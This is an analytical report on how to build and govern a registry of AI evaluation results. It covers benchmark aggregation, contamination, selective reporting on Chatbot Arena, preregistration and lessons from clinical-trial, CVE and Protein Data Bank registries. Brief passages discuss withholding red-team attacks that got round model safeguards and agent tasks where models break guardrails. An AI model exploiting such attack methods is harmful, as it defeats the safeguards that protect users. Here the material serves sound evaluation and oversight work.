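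Artificial Analysis publishes indexes for particular fields, including health care. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each ability by how often it appears in a field's real tasks, so the health care index may be closer to what the hospital needs than the general index. But the finance index gives 30% of its weight to AA-Briefcase, which is also in the general index, so an index named for a field doesn't necessarily use only tests from that field.

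### Missing, leaked and saturated results

Linking can still work when scores are missing, as long as they are missing for reasons unrelated to how the model would have done. Princeton skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because of the cost, which is fairly harmless. A developer that publishes only its good results does more damage, because its model's estimated ability comes out too high and the tests the model took look easier than they are, which lowers the estimates for the other models that took them.

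Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick which results they report. It responds that it also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results whatever the outcome. This is a reasonable defense of the index as a whole, but it is weaker for a new model whose first scores come mostly from its developer.

Contamination works in the same way. If X's true score on test A was 76% and leaked questions raised it to 80%, the leak would make test A look easier and push Y below Z, even though the fault is in X's training data. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others, so the gap between open and closed models may be larger than it appears on the index. No formula can correct for this using the scores alone. Private tests help, and so does comparing a model's results on old and new questions.

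Another difficulty is that saturated tests barely distinguish strong models. Based on the published slopes, a model with an ECI of 166 should score about 98.7% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 174 about 99.8%. The same two models should score about 84% and 91% on WeirdML, so the index has to rely on tests like this to tell them apart.

The formula never reaches 100%, so Epoch records perfect scores as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI alone, 99.9% corresponds to an ECI of about 178, while 99% would correspond to about 167. A model's other scores dilute the effect, but the choice is arbitrary and matters most for the strongest models. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) makes this criticism of the new method. Epoch could publish the index under two or three caps on perfect scores, or drop a benchmark once most leading models have saturated it.

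Item-level methods can sometimes distinguish between models that score near the top of a test. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found 19 models with safety scores between 95% and 100% on HarmBench, but their fitted abilities varied widely. These differences depend on very few answers. On a test of 200 prompts, scores of 98% and 99% differ by two failures, so a registry should not use these differences to rank models without repeated runs.

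### Results that should not offset each other

An average lets a good result make up for a bad one. This is reasonable for coding and science, but much less so for safety. In the Intelligence Index, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 5%. A model that hallucinated 20 percentage points more often would lose one index point, which it could regain by scoring 10 points higher on HLE-Diamond, though few doctors would accept that trade.

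Artificial Analysis prevents some of this within single tasks. On AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks any guardrail during a task scores zero on it, however many objectives it completed. But its overall score still averages failures on some tasks with successes on others.

Combining only the safety tests would not solve the problem, because they measure different things. For example, GLM-5.2 resisted all the known attacks that CAISI tried but did worse than closed US models against new attacks. An average of the two results would hide this weakness. Both 2026 papers that applied item response theory to safety fitted each benchmark separately, which seems the right choice.

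For some tests, whether a high score is good depends on the reader. Epoch's cyber index adds 34 hacking benchmarks to its usual data. A high score appeals to a company that wants to find flaws in its own software but worries a regulator.

### When to give one number, a profile or no aggregate

A single combined score suits readers who want a rough ranking or a trend over time. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that the professional standards for educational testing call for evidence about a test's internal structure when a single score summarizes ability. For a registry, the equivalent is to check that the tests rank the models in broadly the same order. Many models should also have taken more than one of the tests, and each listed model should have at least four scores that are not close to 0% or 100%. The registry should publish the combined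 score with an interval, a date or version, and a link to the scores it combines.

A profile is better when the reader has a particular use in mind, or when the models rank differently in different areas. The hospital is in this position. It could use a general index to draw up a shortlist, but should then choose from that list based on medical results.

A registry should not combine results into one score when a good result on one test cannot make up for a bad one on another, as with most safety results. It can list the results side by side and let buyers set a minimum for each. It also should not combine results when only one or two models have taken both tests. This is true of the tests Y and Z took, so a registry should leave those two models unranked until one has taken the other's test.

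## Results that go unpublished or have to be withheld

Every method of combining results depends on what testers publish, and many results are never published. Some stay private because a developer dislikes a low score, or because a researcher finds nothing surprising and moves on to the next model. Others stay private for good reasons, for example because the test questions explain how to make a weapon. Both kinds leave the same gap in a registry. A registry should try to get the first kind published. When full publication would be dangerous, it should record that the test took place and leave out the sensitive part.

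### Testing ten variants and publishing one

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a new model, all equally good. Each has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and each takes its own random set of 100 questions. Chance gives each score a standard error of 4 points. The developer tests all ten privately and publishes the highest score. The highest of ten independent results lies, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

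expected best score = 80 + 1.54 × 4 ≈ 86%

The published record would overstate the model's score by 6 points even if every field were complete and accurate, and only someone who knew about the other nine runs could tell.

Real variants usually differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score is partly sensible. If their true abilities also vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best score rises to about 89%, and the variant with that score has a true ability of about 84% on average. The developer is right to release that variant, but reporting 89% would overstate its ability by about 5 points on average. Retesting it on new questions would remove this bias.

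### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the organisers let some developers test several unreleased variants at once and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. Google had ten. The researchers saw no private variants from academic laboratories, and suspected that only certain developers knew about the option.

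"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured how much a developer can gain by submitting several versions of a model to Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score. The researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, an open model from Cohere, without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. On the Arena's Elo-style scale, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of head-to-head votes, yet four other models ranked between the copies. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

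Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the standard error was about 10. By the formula above, the best of ten identical copies would gain about 16 points through luck, and the best of 27 about 21. The 38-point gap between the two larger variants gives an E of about 1.1, just above the level at which measurement laboratories look for a real difference. The paper also simulates the effect, but it inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The live tests are therefore better evidence, although they involved only two pairs.

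Private variants also give developers data, because a developer that serves its own model receives every prompt users send to it. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer could therefore climb the leaderboard without making its model much better in general.

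Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this. It also accepts that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model anonymous before its release. Its data end in April 2025, so the Arena may no longer work this way.

The paper mainly recommends that the Arena permanently publish the score of every submitted variant. It also suggests limiting private variants, for example to three at a time per developer. The organisers could do both without anyone's cooperation because they, like any central tester, already hold the full list of submissions. A registry that gathers published results doesn't receive the unpublished scores, so its operators have to ask contributors how many variants they tried.

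### How medicine tackled the same problem

Drug companies have a similar incentive to publish good results and withhold bad ones, and regulators and journals have spent more than two decades trying to stop them. The US government launched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of trials, in 2000. In 2005, leading medical journals began to require registration as a condition of publishing a trial. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and medical devices and required their results to be reported. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, whoever is responsible for such a trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome.

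The law left it unclear which trials it covered. A government rule settled this in 2017, and the first trials it covered had to report in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and found 4,209 trials whose deadline had passed by September 2019. Of these, 1,722 had reported on time, 964 late and 1,523 not at all. Trials run by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

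DeVito and colleagues also cite earlier counts by Prayle and colleagues (2012) and Anderson and colleagues (2015). *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) gives estimates for trials completed by January 2021. The newest official figure is from spring 2026, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting duty had no results in the registry (FDA, 2026).

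| Count | Reported within a year | Reported at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Prayle and colleagues, 2012 | not given | 22% |
| Anderson and colleagues, 2015 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues, data from 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| Ramachandran and colleagues, data from 2021 | about 40% | under 70% |
| FDA, 2026 | not given | 70.4% |

The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. The 2012 and 2015 counts included trials that the law did not cover, which made compliance look worse. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the FDA did not disclose the period it examined, so the agency's figure is not directly comparable with the others. Even so, almost 19 years after the law passed, nearly a third of these trials had no results in the registry.

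### What rules, enforcement and public tracking each achieved

The strongest evidence for rules requiring registration and reporting comes from trials that companies used to get psychiatric and neurological drugs approved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compares earlier trials, which the 2007 law did not cover, with later ones that it did. Companies registered 65 of the 101 earlier trials and posted results for 10. They registered and posted results for all 41 later trials. Among the earlier trials, 29 did not have a positive result. Ten of those went unpublished, and journal articles misleadingly presented another seven. Six of the later trials did not have a positive result. All six appeared in journals, one with a misleading interpretation, but six trials are too few to support a firm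 conclusion.

These companies had a strong reason to comply because they needed the FDA's approval to sell the drug. Most sponsors lack that incentive, which may be why the overall rate was so much lower. Reporting can be very poor without a legal duty. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without results in the registry in October 2020, and the US law covered only four of them.

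By July 2024 the registry held over 500,000 studies, and according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, most of them were not subject to the law. The journals' requirement probably explains part of why they were registered anyway. Researchers seem willing to register when a journal demands it, but posting results afterwards is more work and benefits them less.

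The few sponsors that face enforcement usually respond quickly. The FDA first sends a pre-notice, a letter asking the sponsor to fix the problem within 30 days. Ramachandran and colleagues obtained all 58 pre-notices issued from 2013 to April 2021, of which 57 concerned missing results. By August 2021, over 90% of those 57 recipients had supplied the missing information, typically in about three weeks. The FDA chose whom to write to, so other sponsors might respond less well. But the results were already overdue and typically arrived within weeks of the letters, so the letters probably caused most of the change.

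The FDA has used this tool sparingly. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported letters to two more companies in October. The law allows daily fines, which had reached $14,724 per study when *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* was published. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but found no record of any fine. The FDA later turned down a petition to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

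In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Its commissioner at the time accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise sponsors, instead blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. The fast replies to pre-notices suggest that disorganisation explains a good part of the problem, as does DeVito and colleagues' finding that the odds of reporting were 17 times higher for the sponsors with the most trials than for those with the fewest.

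Public tracking seems to have achieved the least by itself. The Bennett Institute at Oxford University runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists overdue trials and ranks sponsors. DeVito and colleagues described the tracker in 2018, but the share of trials reporting on time stopped rising that July. Tracking does let outsiders measure compliance, which the FDA was not doing publicly. According to UAEM's *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, the FDA also kept its pre-notices private until December 2023, when it published them all.

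The tracker can run automatically because sponsors enter their own completion dates and the law holds them to those dates, even if outdated. However, *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. Posted results can also be wrong. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the journal article in 74% of the large trials they checked.

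### Registering AI evaluations in advance

If the developer with ten variants had to register its tests, it would need to declare all ten runs or say in advance which variant counted. A reader could then see that nine results were missing. Registration also fixes the main score, the prompts and the rules for excluding answers before anyone has seen the results. This matters because a tester who tries many setups is more likely to find a difference by luck. Suppose someone compares two equally good models in 11 setups, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 43% (1 − 0.95¹¹).

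The most detailed proposal for AI is PREP-Eval, a protocol with six phases. Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, ask evaluators to do the following:

1. State the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success.
2. Choose the tests and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and deposit everything so far in a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately.
4. Run pilots, then collect the data.
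5. Carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. Write a final report that explains every departure from the plan, and file it with the original.

Evaluators may change their plans as long as they disclose the changes. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a preregistered audit of prediction models, logged 147 amendments, kept every negative result and restarted four faulty runs. The log is much more informative than a polished methods section. But few readers will check every amendment, so a registry should record whether each one was made before or after the researchers had seen results.

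Nobody has yet shown that PREP-Eval reduces selective reporting. Carro and colleagues apply it to six cases, but five are studies that other researchers had already finished and the sixth is hypothetical. They say the protocol is a poor fit for purely exploratory work and established routine tests, and that human uplift studies may need a different one. The plans also have no dedicated repository. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards leaves commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. A shared registry could fill this gap by storing plans next to results.

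The larger problem is that evaluators can run AI tests cheaply and in private. A clinical trial is hard to hide because it needs patients and doctors. A short benchmark run can cost less than a dollar, and a tester could run it before registering the plan. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, the funding page of a small project, is about tools to prove that the criteria came before the results. A time stamp can show that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that the tester hadn't already run the test. Carro and colleagues suggest having reviewers comment on the plan, because someone who already has the data will struggle to accept even small changes to it.

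Private registration can bring back selective reporting, because a developer could file ten sealed plans and open only the one that gave favorable results. A registry that accepts sealed plans should therefore show how many each tester has filed and open them automatically after a set period, except for parts that are dangerous to publish.

### Why fast model releases make registration harder

Writing a careful plan takes time, and a tester with early access to a model may have only days. Carro and colleagues say that PREP-Eval does not suit very short timelines. A plan that names one model can also go out of date before the tests start. The 12 months that US law gives clinical trials to report results would be too long for AI, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. A deadline of one or two months after testing ends seems more reasonable, at least for ordinary benchmarks.

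Frequent releases also offer a way round the post-registration problem. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how researchers aimed to reduce p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives the desired result) by registering a plan for models that did not yet exist. They first tested 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with 11 configurations each. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, configurations, rules for reading and excluding answers, and thresholds for judging the outcome. The registered plan limited future models to mid-tier conversational models from the same four companies, excluding mini and lite versions. Six eligible models came out afterwards, and the researchers tested them under this plan.

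If outside testers fix their test plan before anyone outside the developer has seen a model, they cannot tune the test to that model. However, the prompts may suit older models better than new ones, so the method works better for comparing models under identical setups than for finding a model's best performance. It also does not restrain developers, who can test their own models before release. The approach is attractive for a registry because one standing plan could cover a year of releases, so evaluators would not have to write a new plan each time.

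*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences and journals ask authors whether they registered their study and, if not, why. It also recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tried and treat unregistered findings as exploratory. A registry could likewise accept unregistered results but label them as unregistered, since refusing them would exclude nearly everything published so far.

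The medical experience also suggests that the registry should automatically mark a plan as overdue once the date the tester gave has passed, so that nobody can leave it "ongoing" forever. It should then send a reminder to a named person, since simple letters worked well on the sponsors who received them. Fewer dull results will go missing if they are easy to submit. A harness that offers to upload every finished run would help with tests that nobody bothers to write up, but not with results that someone wants to hide.

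### Reasons to withhold a result

Some evaluators cannot publish everything. ISED argues for openness by default but lists three kinds of material to hold back.

The questions and correct answers in a benchmark for chemical or biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. ISED suggests publishing how the evaluators made and validated the questions, with invented examples if necessary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for public detail on what such a test covers, how evaluators ran it and how the results shaped decisions, so a public report can be detailed without including the questions.

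Publishing attack methods is dangerous for a similar reason. A full account of how testers got round a model's safeguards would show anyone with access to the model how to do the same. If the developer fixes the weakness and the attack doesn't work on other models, the evaluator can then publish more.

Contamination is the reason to hold back harmless questions. ISED proposes releasing only part of a benchmark and using the unreleased part as a control. Suppose a benchmark has 600 questions, and its owner publishes a random 400 and keeps 200. A model then scores 90% on the public questions and 78% on the held-out ones. The gap has a standard error of:

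√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 400 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.3 points

A gap of 12 points is well outside the 95% margin of about 6.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the split was random, the held-out questions should be about as hard as the public ones, so contamination is the most likely cause. A smaller leak that raised scores by 3 or 4 points would fall within the margin and go unnoticed. ISED also warns that developers can use the released questions to generate similar training data, which could raise scores on both the public and held-out questions and hide the problem.

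When a tester sends held-out questions to a model that the developer hosts, the developer receives them, just as developers with models on Arena receive users' prompts. The tester could ask for a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the prompts, run the model on hardware outside the developer's control as NIST does, or retire the questions after a few uses.

Confidentiality is a more doubtful reason for withholding results. Outside testers usually depend on the developer for early access and may have agreed not to publish certain findings. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes developers as engaging outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It adds that exact replication may be impossible where it would reveal sensitive techniques or company secrets. Some confidentiality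 is legitimate, since testers may see unreleased products or security measures, but it can also hide a bad result, and outsiders can't tell the difference. A record should therefore name who decided to withhold the material. If it was the developer, readers should be as suspicious of the missing result as they would be of an unpublished low score.

### Who should see what

ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight institutions, and the developers of the system. The table applies this distinction to the three kinds of material.

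| Material | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions | Topic, number of questions, how experts checked them, broad result | Questions and answers, after vetting | Detailed findings, and questions if needed for a fix |
| Successful attacks | That safeguards failed, and roughly how much effort it took | Method, and whether it works on other models | Exact prompts, as soon as possible |
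| Held-out questions | Score, number of questions, sample questions | Full set, to check for mistakes | Score only |

The developer needs the most detail about an attack, because it has to fix the weakness, and the least about held-out questions, because they could end up in its training data. A registry therefore needs a separate list of who may see each withheld file, rather than a single "restricted" setting.

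Sensitive files can stay with the tester or a government institute, and the public record only needs to show who holds them. This makes the registry a less attractive target for thieves. But an institute may close or lose the file, so a second holder would be sensible.

### A public record with the sensitive part left out

The fictional record below describes a test of whether a model could help someone produce dangerous chemicals.

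```
{
  "tester": "Example Institute",
  "tie_to_developer": "independent; early access under contract",
  "model": "example-model-2026-10-01",
  "plan_registered": "2026-10-05",
  "test_finished": "2026-10-16",
  "topic": "help with producing dangerous chemicals",
  "number_of_questions": 240,
  "question_checks": "six chemists wrote them, three others reviewed them",
  "result": "above non-expert baseline, below expert baseline",
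  "withheld": ["questions", "answers", "exact score"],
  "reason": "dangerous content",
  "decision_to_withhold": "tester",
  "full_report_held_by": "national AI institute",
  "full_report_hash": "9f2c71...",
  "next_review": "2027-10-01"
}
```

Anyone can see that the test took place, who ran it and roughly how the model did. The registration date shows that the tester filed a plan before the reported end of the test, and the review date keeps the result from staying withheld just because nobody reconsidered it. A regulator that later obtains the full report can recompute the hash, and a mismatch would show that someone had changed the file. The tester should add a long string of random characters to the report before computing the hash. Otherwise, if the file held little more than a score out of 240, an outsider could hash all 241 possible scores and see which one matched.

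The broad result is the most useful field for the public and also the easiest to misread. If non-experts average 30% on these questions and experts average 60%, models that score 31% and 59% would get the same entry. Models that score 59% and 61% would get different entries, although a 2-point gap on 240 questions could easily be chance. The tester should at least fix the bands in the registered plan, so that nobody can move a boundary after seeing the score.

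A reader of this record can no longer check whether the questions measured dangerous ability or ordinary textbook chemistry, or look for grading mistakes like those on CORE-Bench Hard. The reader also cannot compare two models question by question or judge how hard the tester tried to get the model's best performance. Not knowing the tester's effort makes a low result harder to trust than a high one, because weak testing also produces low results.

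A trusted body with access to the full report can do some of this checking and add its findings to the record. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes several kinds of confirmation. Rerunning the questions can expose software faults and grading errors. Reviewing the method can reveal that the questions test the wrong thing, but it will miss faults in the run. Reviewing the reasoning checks only whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. The record should specify which kind took place, because "confirmed by a national institute" could mean any of them, and a regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release would need to know which.

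## Who runs a registry, who pays and who has to contribute

A registry that holds sealed plans and restricted results needs an owner that testers trust and enough money to last for years. It also needs a steady supply of records, so submission may have to be mandatory. AI registries are too young to show what works, but older registries in machine learning, computer security and structural biology have faced the same problems.

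### Ownership: the end of Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code, datasets and benchmark results. According to Coursera's *Papers With Code*, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018. Its leaderboards listed the best published scores on each benchmark, so for several years it was probably the closest thing the field had to a registry of results.

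Facebook, now Meta, bought the site in December 2019. A few months later, Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) still described it as a free, community-driven resource. The same post introduced a checklist for sharing code, which became part of the submission process at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026) reports that Meta gave no notice, although the purchase had come with a public promise to keep the site "neutral, open and free". CodeSOTA offers a competing service, so its account needs some caution, but a commenter on the Hacker News thread *Reviving Papers with Code* (nielz_r, 2026) supports its main point. He says he handled the purchase for Facebook and then managed the team. He wrote that Meta abandoned the original mission and let the site "rot",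 which suggests that the decline began well before the closure.

Much of the old Papers with Code data survived because copies existed outside the website. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds about 576,000 paper entries, 300,000 links between papers and code, and 2,250 rows of evaluation tables. CodeSOTA counted 9,327 leaderboards on the live site, so either a row covers several leaderboards or the archive is incomplete.

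Users certainly lost the working service. The day after the closure, Hugging Face announced a partnership with Meta to replace the site, but the old address led only to a list of trending papers. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, nobody was still maintaining the leaderboards or the API for reading the data.

In May 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team relaunched the site at a slightly different address. In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, Niels (2026) reported that it had about 3,000 results after the first week. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and Niels said on Hacker News that he was checking the results himself for now. Manual checking won't scale far. If each check took one minute, checking as many results as Every Eval Ever holds (about 230,000) would take more than 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of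 full-time work.

Meta also owned leaderboards that ranked its own models. None of these accounts suggests that it altered any scores, but when a registry ranks its owner's products, the owner has to persuade readers that the scores are unaltered every time a result looks odd. An owner without models of its own avoids this problem but may have less money.

Every Eval Ever has broader institutional support. According to EvalEval Coalition's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*, Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI jointly host the coalition behind it. But its data is on Hugging Face's servers, as are the Papers with Code archive and the company's own Community Evals. Hugging Face has been a good host so far, but a change in its strategy could disrupt all three at once.

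A registry can protect itself cheaply against this by publishing its records under an open licence, sending a complete copy to a second organisation every month, and using identifiers that still work if the web address changes. It should also name in advance who will take over if the owner leaves. Papers with Code had copies of its data, but about ten months passed before anyone at Hugging Face relaunched the leaderboards.

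### Money: one sponsor for a catalogue the whole world uses

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. For example, CVE-2024-43573 is a flaw in Windows. Security tools, software companies and governments use these numbers to identify flaws consistently. A registry of AI evaluation results similarly needs one name for each model.

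The programme lets software companies, national agencies and platforms that pay people for reporting flaws become numbering authorities, which assign numbers themselves. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (a different body from CAISI), counts more than 460 of these authorities. CISA pays for the programme, and the non-profit MITRE runs it.

The work of the CVE programme is widely shared, but its money has come from one source. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the programme's board that its contract would run out the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) explains that the website would have stayed up but nobody would have added new flaws. That night CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

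The sums were small for a service with so many users. KrebsOnSecurity reported an award of about $40 million the year before, and The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) put the contract at $57.8 million. The catalogue alone probably costs less, since MITRE wrote in its letter that the contract also covered several related programmes.

The scare started an argument about who should run CVE. On 16 April the board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation, saying that some members had long worried about tying a global resource to a single government sponsor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a more inclusive structure in which other governments help fund and run it.

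CISA wants to stay in charge of the CVE programme, arguing that private bodies would face conflicts of interest because they put shareholders ahead of national security. This is a fair objection to letting software companies control a list of their own flaws, but a weak one against a non-profit with several funders. It also leaves out that the programme nearly stopped because of its government contract. CISA's *CVE Quality for a Cyber Secure Future* (2025), published almost five months later, does acknowledge that many people had asked the agency to consider other sources of funding.

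In January 2026 the board heard that funding would not suddenly stop in March, when the extension ended. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. A law would make it harder to drop the programme by accident, but it would also tie the catalogue more closely to one government.

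An AI registry would be safer with at least two funders whose grants end in different years. Governments could reasonably be among them, since their own institutes need comparable results. AI developers could contribute too, but preferably to a common fund, so that no company can threaten to withdraw its money over a particular score.

### Workload: more records than anyone can check

A CVE number is of limited use until someone adds how severe the flaw is and which products it affects. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, used to try to do this for every flaw in the CVE catalogue.

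NIST (2026) gave up that goal in April. Submissions of flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. NIST's analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that had built up since early 2024. NIST's Harold Booth said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

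NIST now completes entries only for flaws that meet certain criteria, such as those in software that the US federal government uses. Everything else goes into the database with the label "lowest priority", and users can email NIST to ask it to complete a particular entry. NIST also moved its backlog of flaws from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

The gap will probably widen. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 new CVE records this year, and CISA expects AI tools to keep adding to the pressure. If NIST completed 42,000 entries again, it would cover about 44% of the forecast total.

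NIST also no longer routinely calculates its own severity score for a flaw when the numbering authority has already supplied one. This saves work, but it matters for AI registries because it removes an independent check. Many numbering authorities are the companies that made the faulty software, so the only score is now often the company's own.

Every Eval Ever also needs a person to review each submission. If submissions grew at the CVE rate, maintainers would have more than three and a half times as much to review after five years. They could follow NIST and review only the most important records, such as those for widely used models and for tests that inform safety decisions, as long as they labelled the rest as unreviewed. They should not copy NIST's compromise on severity scores, because readers need to be able to see in the registry which results are independent.

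CISA has begun to look at the quality of records as well as their number. In its September 2026 framework, it suggests measuring, among other things, the share of records that meet set criteria and how often records need correcting after publication. Infosecurity Magazine points out that the framework sets no targets or deadlines. Both measures would suit an AI registry, which could calculate them automatically.

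### Duty: why biologists deposit their structures

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) stores the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. It opened in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US with seven structures. For years afterwards, many researchers published a structure without depositing the coordinates of its atoms, so nobody else could check or reuse the result.

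Researchers in the field campaigned for a rule, and in 1989 the International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines that asked authors to deposit their coordinates when they published. Authors could keep the data private for up to a year. Journals adopted the policy, and in 1998 *Science* and *Nature* stopped allowing this delay. The archive passed 200,000 structures in 2023.

The rule works because it asks for the data at the moment when the researcher wants something in return:

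1. The researcher submits the structure and the supporting data to the archive.
2. The archive's staff check the entry, give it an identifier and produce a report on its quality.
3. The journal asks for the identifier before it publishes the paper.
4. The archive releases the structure when the paper appears.

An editor can check compliance in seconds without understanding the data. US rules, by contrast, give researchers up to a year after their last main measurement to report clinical trial results, and by then many have moved on to other work.

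The PDB also avoided the dependence on one funder that ended Papers with Code. In the late 1990s its management moved from Brookhaven to a consortium of other institutions, and the archive carried on. Partner organisations in the US, Europe and Japan now accept deposits and distribute the same data, so losing one funder would not close it.

AI evaluators could not simply copy the rule. Biologists largely agreed on what a deposit should contain before journals required one, but evaluators still disagree about this. Many AI results also appear in company announcements, government reports and leaderboards, which journals don't control. Finally, publishing test data can damage the test. The PDB became more valuable when Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, but a developer that trained a model on a registry's test questions would make the model's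 scores on them worthless.

Most of the runs in Every Eval Ever were collected from papers, usually after their authors had moved on to other work. Journals and conferences could help a lot by asking for a record identifier, because authors would then fill in the temperature and output limit while they still had the logs. The NeurIPS code checklist shows that a conference can add such a step to its submission process.

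### Governance of Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever cannot require anyone to contribute, so it relies on volunteers and rewards. Batzner and colleagues describe three roles. Core maintainers look after the software, review submissions and make the final decision on disputed proposals. Contributors submit data, converters or suggestions. Community reviewers are volunteer experts who comment on proposals in their own field. A contributor can become a maintainer after several contributions, if the community accepts them.

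Maintainers handle routine matters, such as fixing bugs, accepting valid records and adding optional fields. Larger changes, such as those that would break existing software, go through a public process. Someone proposes the change and describes the problem it solves, and the community discusses it, with help from outside experts if necessary. The maintainers then accept, amend, postpone or reject it by consensus. If they can't agree, the majority decides and the objections go in the change log. Old records remain valid under the version of the schema that their contributors used.

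Disputes about data are handled differently. Batzner and colleagues imagine that an agent's developers object to a leaderboard result because the leaderboard used an outdated harness, while another contributor defends it as the public result at the time. The maintainers would mark the record as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new run, but would not decide which run is right. Volunteers would not have to judge between companies, but readers would have to decide for themselves which run to trust.

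The people behind the project include staff of IBM, Hugging Face and Meta, which all release models, but the governance rules do not require maintainers to step aside when a dispute involves their employer. The rules also do not name a long-term funder or a successor host. The project expects its rules to keep changing, and a rule on stepping aside would be easier to agree on now than during a dispute.

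The main reward for contributing is credit. Contributors appear in the project's public history, and those who add substantially to a release become co-authors of the paper about it. The first such paper has nearly 50 authors. Co-authorship is a strong incentive for academics, who need publications, but a weak one for a testing company or a government institute. It also rewards adding data before a release more than maintaining it afterwards.

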